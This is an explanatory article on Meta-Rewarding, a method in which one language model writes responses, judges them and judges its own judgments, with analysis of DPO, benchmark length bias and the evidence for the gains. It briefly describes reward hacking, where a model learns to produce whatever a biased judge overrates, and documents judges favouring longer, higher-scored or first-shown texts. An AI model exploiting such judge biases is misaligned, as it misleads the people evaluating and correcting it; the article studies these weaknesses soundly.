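# Meta-Rewarding Language Models: training a model to judge its own judgments

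## Where Meta-Rewarding came from and how it works

Meta-Rewarding trains a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, on feedback the model generates itself. The same model has three roles. As the actor, it writes responses to prompts. As the judge, it scores each response out of 5 against a written rubric, and its reasoning and score form a judgment. As the meta-judge, it compares two of its own judgments of the same response and decides which is more accurate. The results become training data, and the retrained model repeats the cycle. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, sixteen months after releasing a first version as a preprint. They work at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University.

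Only the third role is new. The rest of the method comes from earlier work on training with preferences and on using language models as judges.

### Training on preferences

A language model trained only on raw text continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with calendar entries and fragments of legislation. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

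Part of that further training relies on comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those choices by scoring each answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF still dominates the stage that shapes style and other hard-to-quantify preferences.

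Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when $y_1$ has a reward 1 higher.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. They began with the usual goal of the last step of RLHF, which is to earn as much reward as possible minus a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it stood before preference training. This problem has an exact solution, and rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the probabilities that the two models give to an answer:

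$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x.$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward last term drops out. What remains is the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

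Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected texts of a preference pair, and the average is over all pairs. Training makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the update.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its reference before the preference pairs have little further effect on it, and a smaller $\beta$ allows more movement. Wu and colleagues use 0.1. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, and each pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen text 148 times as probable as before and the rejected text 1/148 as probable. The two logarithms shift by 5 in opposite directions, so the gap between them is 10. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 1, for a loss of about 0.31. With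 $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 would give the same loss.

### A language model as the judge

The DPO formula doesn't require a person to have chosen between the two texts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well a language model can make this choice in a person's place. On 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither side declared a tie, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

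The same experiments exposed two biases. Zheng and colleagues showed three models pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. All three tended to favour the answer shown first, which is called positional bias. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 also showed length bias, preferring a list padded with reworded copies of its own items to the original 91% of the time. To deal with positional bias, Zheng and colleagues recommended judging each pair twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree.

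They also compared two formats for the judge's task. Scoring one answer at a time takes little compute but can miss small differences. Comparing answers in pairs catches more of them, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Meta-Rewarding scores responses individually and compares judgments in pairs.

### Self-Rewarding

In standard RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the language model trains against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this as a bottleneck, because neither the frozen model nor the human choices behind it improve during training. They had one model both write responses and score them, so that its scoring could improve along with its writing. They presented the method at ICML in July 2024, and four of the eight people behind Meta-Rewarding had also worked on it.

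Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion adjustable parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample judgments (the evaluation fine-tuning, or EFT, data). This produced $M_1$. In each later iteration, a fixed second model wrote new prompts, and the current model wrote four responses to each and scored every response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, unless the scores were equal, and DPO on these pairs produced the next model. Training used 3,964 pairs for $M_2$ and 6,942 for $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised step as the first of three iterations, so only the second and third use rewards from the model itself.

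The main result is a rising score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ won 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of the comparisons. $M_3$ ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard at the time. Its answers were also more than twice as long as $M_1$'s, which Yuan and colleagues noted may explain part of the gain.

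The judge also improved, although the loop contained no preference pairs of judgments. On pairs of responses that people had ranked, $M_1$ agreed with the human order 78.7% of the time and $M_3$ 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suspected that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets somewhat better at judging.

That side effect is the weak point Wu and colleagues set out to address. The Self-Rewarding loop trains directly for better responses but not for better judgments. They argued that if the judge does not improve, the actor either soon stops improving, because the scores no longer separate good responses from slightly better ones, or learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, which is known as reward hacking. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), presents this as a hypothesis, while the conference version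 states it as fact. The conference version is right about what the loop trains for, but the rise from 78.7% to 81.7% suggests that a judge can improve without direct training. How much direct training adds has to be measured.

### One iteration of Meta-Rewarding

Each iteration begins with 5,000 prompts. The actor writes seven responses to each, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differ. This makes 35,000 responses, minus a few duplicates. The judge then evaluates each remaining response 11 times, producing up to 385,000 judgments.

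Meta-Rewarding uses the judging prompt from Self-Rewarding. The prompt's rubric gives a response one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, being comprehensive and well organized, and showing expertise with nothing superfluous. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the additive points with descriptions of five grades of quality, their baseline model's agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

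A program extracts the score from each judgment, discards judgments without a valid score, and averages the rest for each response. Averaging is necessary because a five-point scale produces many ties. For each prompt, a response with a high average becomes the chosen response in a preference pair and one with a low average becomes the rejected response, subject to a rule that favours shorter responses. Up to this point, the procedure is the same as Self-Rewarding but with more samples.

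The new part is the training data for the judge. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues pick the response whose 11 scores vary most, because they expect the judge to be least certain there. If the scores range from 2 to 5, some of the judgments must be wrong, whereas eleven 4s would leave little to choose between. The meta-judge receives the prompt, the response, the rubric and two of the judgments, explains which judgment follows the rubric more accurately, and picks a winner. It compares every pair of judgments in both orders. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, so one selected response takes up to 110 calls, and 5,000 prompts take up to 550,000, which is more calls than the judge makes. The whole process yields at most 5,000 pairs of responses and 5,000 pairs of judgments.

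Swapping the order does not remove positional bias by itself, so the method also weights each win by the place in which the winning judgment stood. Let $win_{1\mathrm{st}}$ and $win_{2\mathrm{nd}}$ be the total numbers of wins for judgments shown first and second. The weights are

$$\omega_1 = \frac{win_{2\mathrm{nd}}}{win_{1\mathrm{st}} + win_{2\mathrm{nd}}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{win_{1\mathrm{st}}}{win_{1\mathrm{st}} + win_{2\mathrm{nd}}}.$$

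A win counts for less in the position that wins more often. If judgments shown first win 60% of the time, a win in first position has weight 0.4 and a win in second position has weight 0.6.

Take two judgments, $m$ and $n$. Let $f_{mn}$ equal 1 if $m$ beats $n$ when $m$ stands first, and let $s_{mn}$ equal 1 if $m$ beats $n$ when $m$ stands second. Both are 0 otherwise, so a tie or an unreadable answer adds nothing. The battle matrix collects the weighted wins of $m$ over $n$:

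$$B_{mn} = \omega_1 f_{mn} + \omega_2 s_{mn}.$$

Because the two weights add up to 1, a judgment that beats another in both orders gets an entry of exactly 1.

The last step turns the matrix into one number per judgment, an Elo score, named after the rating system for chess players. The method looks for the scores $\varepsilon$ under which the recorded wins are most likely:

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\; \sum_{m \neq n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

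Here $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$ is again the Bradley–Terry probability, applied to judgments. The highest-scoring judgment becomes the chosen text and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected text. A filter drops pairs whose chosen judgment is too long.

An invented case with three judgments, A, B and C, shows the arithmetic. Suppose judgments shown second have won 70% of all comparisons, so that $\omega_1 = 0.7$ and $\omega_2 = 0.3$. A beats B in both orders, and B beats C in both orders. Between A and C, whichever stands first wins. The weighted wins are then:

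| Wins of | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | – | 1.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | – |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.57 for A, 0 for B and −0.57 for C. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. A becomes the chosen judgment and C the rejected one.

When A was compared with C, whichever response came first won, so the two entries of 0.7 cancel out and only the comparisons with B determine the ranking. The split still brings the scores of A and C closer together. If each had won from second place instead, the entries would have been 0.3 each way, the effect would have been weaker, and the scores would have been about 1.13, 0 and −1.13. The weights can never break an even split like this. They matter more directly when one of the two orders ends in a tie or an unreadable answer, because the one remaining win then counts as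 0.7 if the winner came first and 0.3 if it came second.

DPO then trains the model on both sets of pairs. For a pair of responses, $x$ in the loss formula is the user's prompt. For a pair of judgments, $x$ is the whole judging prompt, including the rubric, question and response, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the texts of the better and worse judgments. The meta-judge is not trained directly and changes only because it shares its parameters with the other two roles.

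*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), describes other uses of meta-judges. In some systems, several models score a judgment and discard it if it falls below a threshold. Others merge a pool of judgments into one verdict. These systems filter or combine judgments that have already been made, whereas Meta-Rewarding uses comparisons between judgments to train the model that made them.

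### The schedule and the human data behind it

Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the seed model, which is much smaller than the one in the Self-Rewarding experiments. They first fine-tuned it on the EFT data and then ran four iterations, each with 5,000 prompts from a set of 20,000.

| Model | Starting point | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | EFT data |
| $M_1$ | SFT | response pairs and judgment pairs made by SFT |
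| $M_2$ | $M_1$ | response pairs and judgment pairs made by $M_1$ |
| $M_3$ | $M_2$ | response pairs made by $M_2$ |
| $M_4$ | $M_3$ | response pairs made by $M_3$ |

Meta-Rewarding trains the model as a judge only in the first two iterations, because growing biases in the meta-judge prevented further judge training. The full run includes up to 1.54 million judgments and 1.1 million meta-judge comparisons.

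The paper's abstract presents the results as evidence that models can improve themselves "without human supervision". The first reason to read that phrase narrowly is that the EFT data derives from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues assembled with more than 13,500 volunteers (*OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). The volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked competing replies to the same message, and a voting procedure merged conflicting rankings into one.

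These rankings don't include the scores out of 5 or the reasons that a judge has to learn to write. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and used it to write a justification and a score for each reply. They kept the judgments whose scores put the replies in the same order as the volunteers had, then removed some examples with the most common score, 4, to spread the scores more evenly. The 8-billion-parameter seed model therefore first learned to judge from examples that matched human rankings but were written by a model almost nine times its size.

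Wu and colleagues write that they used no extra human data beyond the seed model "except the EFT dataset", but human data also played a part in other steps. They settled on 11 judgments per response because early experiments showed no better correlation with human judgments beyond that number. Llama-2-70B-Chat generated the 20,000 prompts by imitating a handful of examples at a time, most of them human-written. The seed model had also been trained on human data. Meta lists RLHF among the training steps of its instruction-tuned Llama 3 models and says their fine-tuning data includes over 10 million human-annotated examples. The method does, however, use no new human labels once the loop is running.

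## Benchmark results and the control of response length

Wu and colleagues tested the actor on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Versions of GPT-4 grade all three, and no people rated the responses. The best-known result is on AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 22.92% for the seed model to 39.44% after four iterations. Most of that rise also appears in a Self-Rewarding run with no meta-judge, so the meta-judge could account for only the last few points, which could also have other causes.

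### How GPT-4 grades the responses

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the reference answers and to grade the tested model. For each prompt, the grader receives the reference answer and the tested model's answer in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the reference scores 50%.

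The grader has a strong length bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the grader's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

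Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the reference model, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ their answers to prompt $x$. The $\theta$ terms stand for overall quality. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much length affects the verdicts, and the tanh function flattens out, so that extra length matters less and less. The last term allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the reference model. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average what remains over all prompts:

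$$\text{win rate}^{\mathrm{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right].$$

Suppose for one prompt the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.4. The regression predicts a 50% chance that the answer wins as written, but 40% if both answers were the same length.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions about length. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction may also remove some deserved credit, because longer answers can contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the effect of length on win rates to the amount of information in a response, which it separates from qualities such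 as correctness.

Arena-Hard uses harder questions, 500 prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected from Chatbot Arena in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Each answer from the tested model is compared with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo writes its own solution to each prompt and then grades the two answers, once in each order. Resampling the 1,000 verdicts gives a confidence interval for each score.

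MT-Bench has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, and GPT-4 grades the replies out of 10. It is by far the least precise of the three benchmarks. When Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models, the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% on MT-Bench.

By 2026 the original scores are mainly of historical interest. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a second version of Arena-Hard with newer opponents and leaves out MT-Bench. It still reports AlpacaEval 2 for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but with the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B as the grader, so its best score of 33.53% is not comparable with the 39.44% from 2024. A score of 39.44% is also no longer high for a model of this size. LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0* page lists IBM's Granite 3.3 8B at 62.7%.

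Researchers also know more about the graders' limits. AlpacaEval's developers caution in the documentation for its software, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, that graders may favour style over factual accuracy and that the prompts may not represent advanced use. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, scored only 56.57% on difficult pairs of responses, where guessing would get about half right. *FairJudge* (2026) still treats MT-Bench as an established protocol, but lists robustness among the open problems of model judges.

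### Keeping responses short during training

The length-controlled win rate corrects a score after training, but it does not stop the model from learning to write longer responses. Yuan and colleagues reported that in the original Self-Rewarding experiments, the average response on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. A judge with a length bias gives long responses slightly higher scores, so they are chosen more often as the preferred response, and each iteration starts from a wordier model.

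Wu and colleagues changed the way the method picks preference pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the responses to one prompt. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 defines two tiers:

$$\text{top tier: } [(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}], \qquad \text{bottom tier: } [S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}].$$

The method treats responses within a tier as about equally good. It chooses the shortest response in the top tier and rejects the longest in the bottom tier.

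Take seven invented responses with scores from 3.6 to 4.8:

| Response | Average score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 |
| C | 4.4 | 1,500 |
| D | 4.2 | 1,900 |
| E | 4.0 | 2,400 |
| F | 3.8 | 1,700 |
| G | 3.6 | 1,200 |

With $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier runs from 4.32 to 4.8 and the bottom tier from 3.6 to 4.08. C is the shortest response in the top tier (A, B and C), and E is the longest in the bottom tier (E, F and G), so the model learns to prefer C to E, which is 900 characters longer. With $\rho = 0$, each tier contains only a single score, and the model learns to prefer A to G, which is 1,400 characters shorter.

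The drawback is a weaker signal about quality. A scores 1.2 points higher than G, but C scores only 0.4 points higher than E. At $\rho = 0.4$ the gap can be as small as a fifth of the full range of scores, which is 0.24 points here. Above $\rho = 0.5$ the tiers overlap.

For the fourth iteration, Wu and colleagues tried several values:

| Method | $\rho$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
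|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| Self-Rewarding | 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| Self-Rewarding | 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0 | left blank | left blank | 2,212 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.3 | left blank | left blank | 2,127 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.35 | left blank | left blank | 2,067 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.4 | 39.44% | 39.45% | 2,003 |

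A higher $\rho$ shortens the responses but improves the length-controlled win rate by only about one point, and the evidence for that improvement comes from Self-Rewarding alone. There is no way to tell how much of Meta-Rewarding's 39.44% depends on the choice of $\rho$. The preprint also includes a cruder remedy, a filter on responses longer than 2,500 characters, which left Self-Rewarding at 32.90%. The conference version omits that result.

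Length does not explain the overall gain on AlpacaEval. The final model's responses average 2,003 characters, compared with 1,899 for the seed model and 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model. Because the final model's responses are so close in length to the reference's, its raw and length-controlled win rates are nearly equal.

### Where the gain comes from

The Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding runs both start from the seed model after its training on EFT data, and both last four iterations. That makes it possible to divide the total gain into steps:

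| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Step | Arena-Hard | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 22.92% | | 20.6% | |
| After EFT training | 25.47% | +2.55 | 24.2% | +3.6 |
| After Self-Rewarding | 35.49% | +10.02 | 27.3% | +3.1 |
| After Meta-Rewarding | 39.44% | +3.95 | 29.1% | +1.8 |

On AlpacaEval, the ordinary Self-Rewarding loop supplies about 61% of the gain and the switch to Meta-Rewarding about 24%. EFT training may contribute less than it appears to. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the seed model themselves, it scored 24.57%, higher than the published score, and they attributed the difference to the prompt format. With 24.57% as the baseline, EFT training added only 0.90 points.

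On Arena-Hard, the largest single gain comes from EFT training, before the model has judged any of its own responses. The total gain is solid, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.6 to 22.4 for the seed model and 26.8 to 31.2 for the final one. The evidence that Meta-Rewarding improves on Self-Rewarding is weak, because Self-Rewarding's interval of 25.3 to 29.5 overlaps heavily with Meta-Rewarding's. One iteration earlier, Self-Rewarding was ahead, with 28.2% to Meta-Rewarding's 27.6%.

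Results on MT-Bench were mixed. Meta-Rewarding raised the first-turn score from 8.319 to 8.738, but the second-turn score fell from 7.911 to 7.838. Self-Rewarding finished at 8.381 on the first turn and 7.675 on the second. All the training prompts were single-turn, so a small loss on follow-up questions is unsurprising. Wu and colleagues describe the second-turn score as improved in iterations 3 and 4, but only iteration 3, at 7.950, beat the seed model.

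The gains also depend on the subject. Wu and colleagues sorted the AlpacaEval prompts into 18 categories and found improvement in 17, with large gains in science, gaming and literature but only slight ones in travel and mathematics. Yuan and colleagues had seen the same weakness in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that Self-Rewarding mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. GPT-4 also grades mathematics poorly without a reference solution. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

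Wu and colleagues made two comparisons with outside reward models. SPPO, another iterative method, starts from the same Llama model but takes its feedback from a reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. It reached 38.77% on AlpacaEval, 0.67 points below Meta-Rewarding. That is close enough to call a tie, which is a good result for a model that scores its own work. They also used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger external reward model, to choose the response pairs for the first iteration, which gave 24.63%, against 27.85% with the model's own scores. They suspect that Starling's length bias caused the lower score. One iteration is too little to show that self-judging beats external reward models in general.

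The final model's apparent quality depends heavily on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval it finished above GPT-4-0314, which scores 35.3% in the table published by Dubois and colleagues. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4-0314 is the opponent, its win rate was only 29.1%. The difference is probably partly due to AlpacaEval's everyday prompts, which resemble the training prompts more closely than Arena-Hard's do.

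Wu and colleagues' results with a single 8-billion-parameter model show that such a loop can make GPT-4 prefer a model's answers without new human labels. They do not show whether a larger model would gain as much, or whether people would agree with GPT-4. Two other studies offer some indirect reassurance about GPT-4's judgments. Dubois and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo did. Yuan and colleagues compared Self-Rewarding responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and also preferred the later iterations. Wu and colleagues did not run such a check on Meta-Rewarding's responses.

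### Does the meta-judge deserve the last 3.95 points?

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to judge training. The appendix shows that the runs also differ in other training details, although the baseline's label, "Self-Rewarding + LC" (length control), suggests that they differ only in the meta-judge. In the table below, each pair of settings lists Self-Rewarding first and Meta-Rewarding second. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the last column shows which epoch's model went on to the next iteration.

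| Iteration | AlpacaEval gap | Judgment pairs in Meta-Rewarding | $\rho$ | Epoch used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | yes | 0 / 0 | 5 / 6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | yes | 0 / 0.32 | 1 / 4 |
| 3 | 0.58 | no | 0 / 0.32 | 2 / 2 |
| 4 | 3.95 | no | 0.1 / 0.4 | 2 / 2 |

Self-Rewarding used the tier rule only in its last iteration. Its only earlier length control was a filter on long responses in iteration 1. In iteration 2, the Meta-Rewarding model trained for four passes over its data, compared with one for the Self-Rewarding model. Wu and colleagues list these choices but don't explain how they made them.

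The timing of the gains also fits poorly with the explanation that better judging produced them. The model from iteration 2 had received all the judge training and scored the responses for iteration 3, so iteration 3 should have benefited, but Meta-Rewarding's lead shrank to 0.58 points. It widened to 3.95 only in iteration 4, when neither method trained on judgment pairs and both had just raised $\rho$. The benefit of a better judge could build up slowly, since each model inherits what the previous one learned, but such a delay is hard to distinguish from chance. The MT-Bench results fit the explanation better, because Meta-Rewarding's first-turn lead was largest in iteration 2, at 0.59 points, though that iteration also had the extra passes.

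Chance could account for some of the gap. If every AlpacaEval comparison were a plain win or loss, the difference between two independent scores at this level would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The true figure is probably lower, because both models answer the same prompts and the grader gives probabilities. But the standard error reflects only the choice of prompts. Repeating the training could also shift the scores, and Wu and colleagues report one run of each method.

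The best evidence in the paper's favor is the baseline's score at $\rho = 0.3$. Stronger length control in the last iteration raised Self-Rewarding only to 35.83%, still 3.61 points below Meta-Rewarding, so an unlucky choice of $\rho$ in that iteration does not explain the gap. The different values of $\rho$ also gave the two methods almost the same response length, 2,005 and 2,003 characters, so the values may have been chosen to make the comparison fair. The settings in iterations 2 and 3 could still explain the gap. Ruling them out would take a Self-Rewarding run with the same $\rho$ and the same number of passes throughout, preferably repeated several times.

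## Did the model become a better judge?

After four iterations, the model agreed with GPT-4 more often than the seed model had about which response was better. But its agreement with human rankings was almost the same at the end as at the start. Training on pairs of judgments also pushed the judge's scores towards the maximum of 5 and made the meta-judge much more biased.

### Three tests of the judge

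All three tests use prompts from Open Assistant that do not appear in the training data. The judge scores each response 11 times, as it does during training, and the averages determine which response it prefers.

For the test on fixed pairs, the seed model wrote two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo compared them in both orders. Wu and colleagues kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo's two verdicts matched and tested every judge on them.

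For the test on self-selected pairs, the seed model wrote seven responses to each prompt. The judge picked the best and the worst, and GPT-4 compared those two. This is much like the judge's task in training, where it also has to find the best and worst of seven responses. But each judge is tested on the pairs it selects, so two judges' scores can differ partly because one chose easier pairs.

The last of the three tests compares the judge's decisions with people's, using 190 prompts with 580 responses that Open Assistant volunteers had ranked. It is the only test that doesn't use GPT-4, which also graded the model's answers on AlpacaEval.

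Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the reference choose the same response, counting each tie as half a match. Agreement without ties excludes tied pairs. If a judge matches the reference on 50 pairs, contradicts it on 30 and ties on 20, its agreement is 60%, or 62.5% without ties.

For the human rankings there is also a Spearman correlation, which compares two complete orderings. For $n$ responses without ties it is

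$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With three responses, about the average here, a judge that swaps the top two gets 0.5. The reported figure is the average over all prompts.

| Judge | Fixed pairs, without ties | Self-selected pairs, without ties | Spearman correlation with people |
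|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 56.49% | 61.03% | 0.315 |
| After EFT training | 51.79% | 73.51% | 0.321 |
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 1 | 57.97% | 59.59% | 0.298 |
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 2 | 53.43% | 60.00% | 0.347 |
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 3 | 55.90% | 72.68% | 0.251 |
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 4 | 53.12% | 78.42% | 0.283 |
| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 1 | 57.23% | 68.75% | 0.210 |
| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 2 | 56.58% | 72.34% | 0.382 |
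| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 3 | 61.24% | 76.80% | 0.329 |
| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 4 | 59.54% | 79.33% | 0.326 |

### Agreement with GPT-4

On the fixed pairs, none of the judges did much better than guessing, which would give 50%. Meta-Rewarding's lead over Self-Rewarding grew to 6.42 points in iteration 4. For a judge that agrees with GPT-4 55% of the time, the standard error of a rate measured on 170 pairs is

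$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{170}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 points. The difference between two independent rates would have a standard error of about 5.4 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because both judges scored the same pairs, but a gap of 6.42 points could still be chance.

The published percentages fit a total of 168 pairs. Based on that total, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 78 pairs, disagreed on 53 and tied on 37. The Self-Rewarding judge agreed on 85, disagreed on 75 and tied on 8. The Meta-Rewarding judge had slightly fewer agreements but far fewer disagreements because it tied more often. If each tie counts as half an agreement, its lead falls to 4.47 percentage points.

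The largest gap in the paper between Meta-Rewarding and Self-Rewarding was on the self-selected pairs. In iteration 2, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 72.34% of these pairs and the Self-Rewarding judge on 60.00%, a gap of 12.34 points. But the judge had already agreed with GPT-4 on 73.51% after EFT training alone, before the loop began. Training on judgments therefore seems to have preserved the judge's existing skill rather than improved it.

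Both methods improved in iterations 3 and 4, when neither used pairs of judgments. Self-Rewarding nearly caught up, finishing 0.91 points behind without ties. With ties included, the two methods finished at 64.44% and 64.50%. Over the whole loop, Self-Rewarding gained 4.91 points without ties and Meta-Rewarding gained 5.82, so most of the improvement did not require a meta-judge. This fits Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that judging improves as a side effect of better instruction following.

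### Agreement with people

The judge's correlation with human rankings was 0.315 for the seed model and 0.321 after EFT training. It rose to 0.382 in iteration 2 but fell to 0.326 by iteration 4, so the four iterations together added almost nothing. The final judge still did better than Self-Rewarding's, which scored 0.283, but mainly because Self-Rewarding's judge had got worse.

The judge's scores also changed erratically between iterations. After the first round of judge training, the correlation dropped to 0.210, the lowest value in the table, and agreement including ties fell from 63.20% to 57.73%. One iteration later, both measures reached their highest values, 0.382 and 66.64%. Self-Rewarding's correlation changed by almost 0.1 between iterations 2 and 3 without any training on judgments.

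Part of this change is probably noise. With three responses per prompt and no ties, the correlation for each prompt can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and the average over 190 prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The rise of 0.067 from the seed model to iteration 2 may be real, but it is weak evidence that the method teaches a model to judge as people do.

### How a preference for high scores took over

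Wu and colleagues also measured what the meta-judge preferred. In iteration 1 the meta-judge was the model after EFT, and in iteration 2 it was the model after one round of Meta-Rewarding.

| Share of comparisons won by | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the judgment with the higher score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| the judgment shown first, all comparisons | 43.92% | 68.11% |
| the judgment shown first, equal scores | 47.79% | 87.75% |
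| the judgment shown first, different scores | 41.12% | 56.18% |

By iteration 2, two simple rules predict most of the meta-judge's verdicts. The judgment with the higher score wins, and when the scores are equal, the one shown first usually wins. Neither rule depends on the quality of the reasoning. The position weights can't correct the preference for the first judgment, because they never break an even split.

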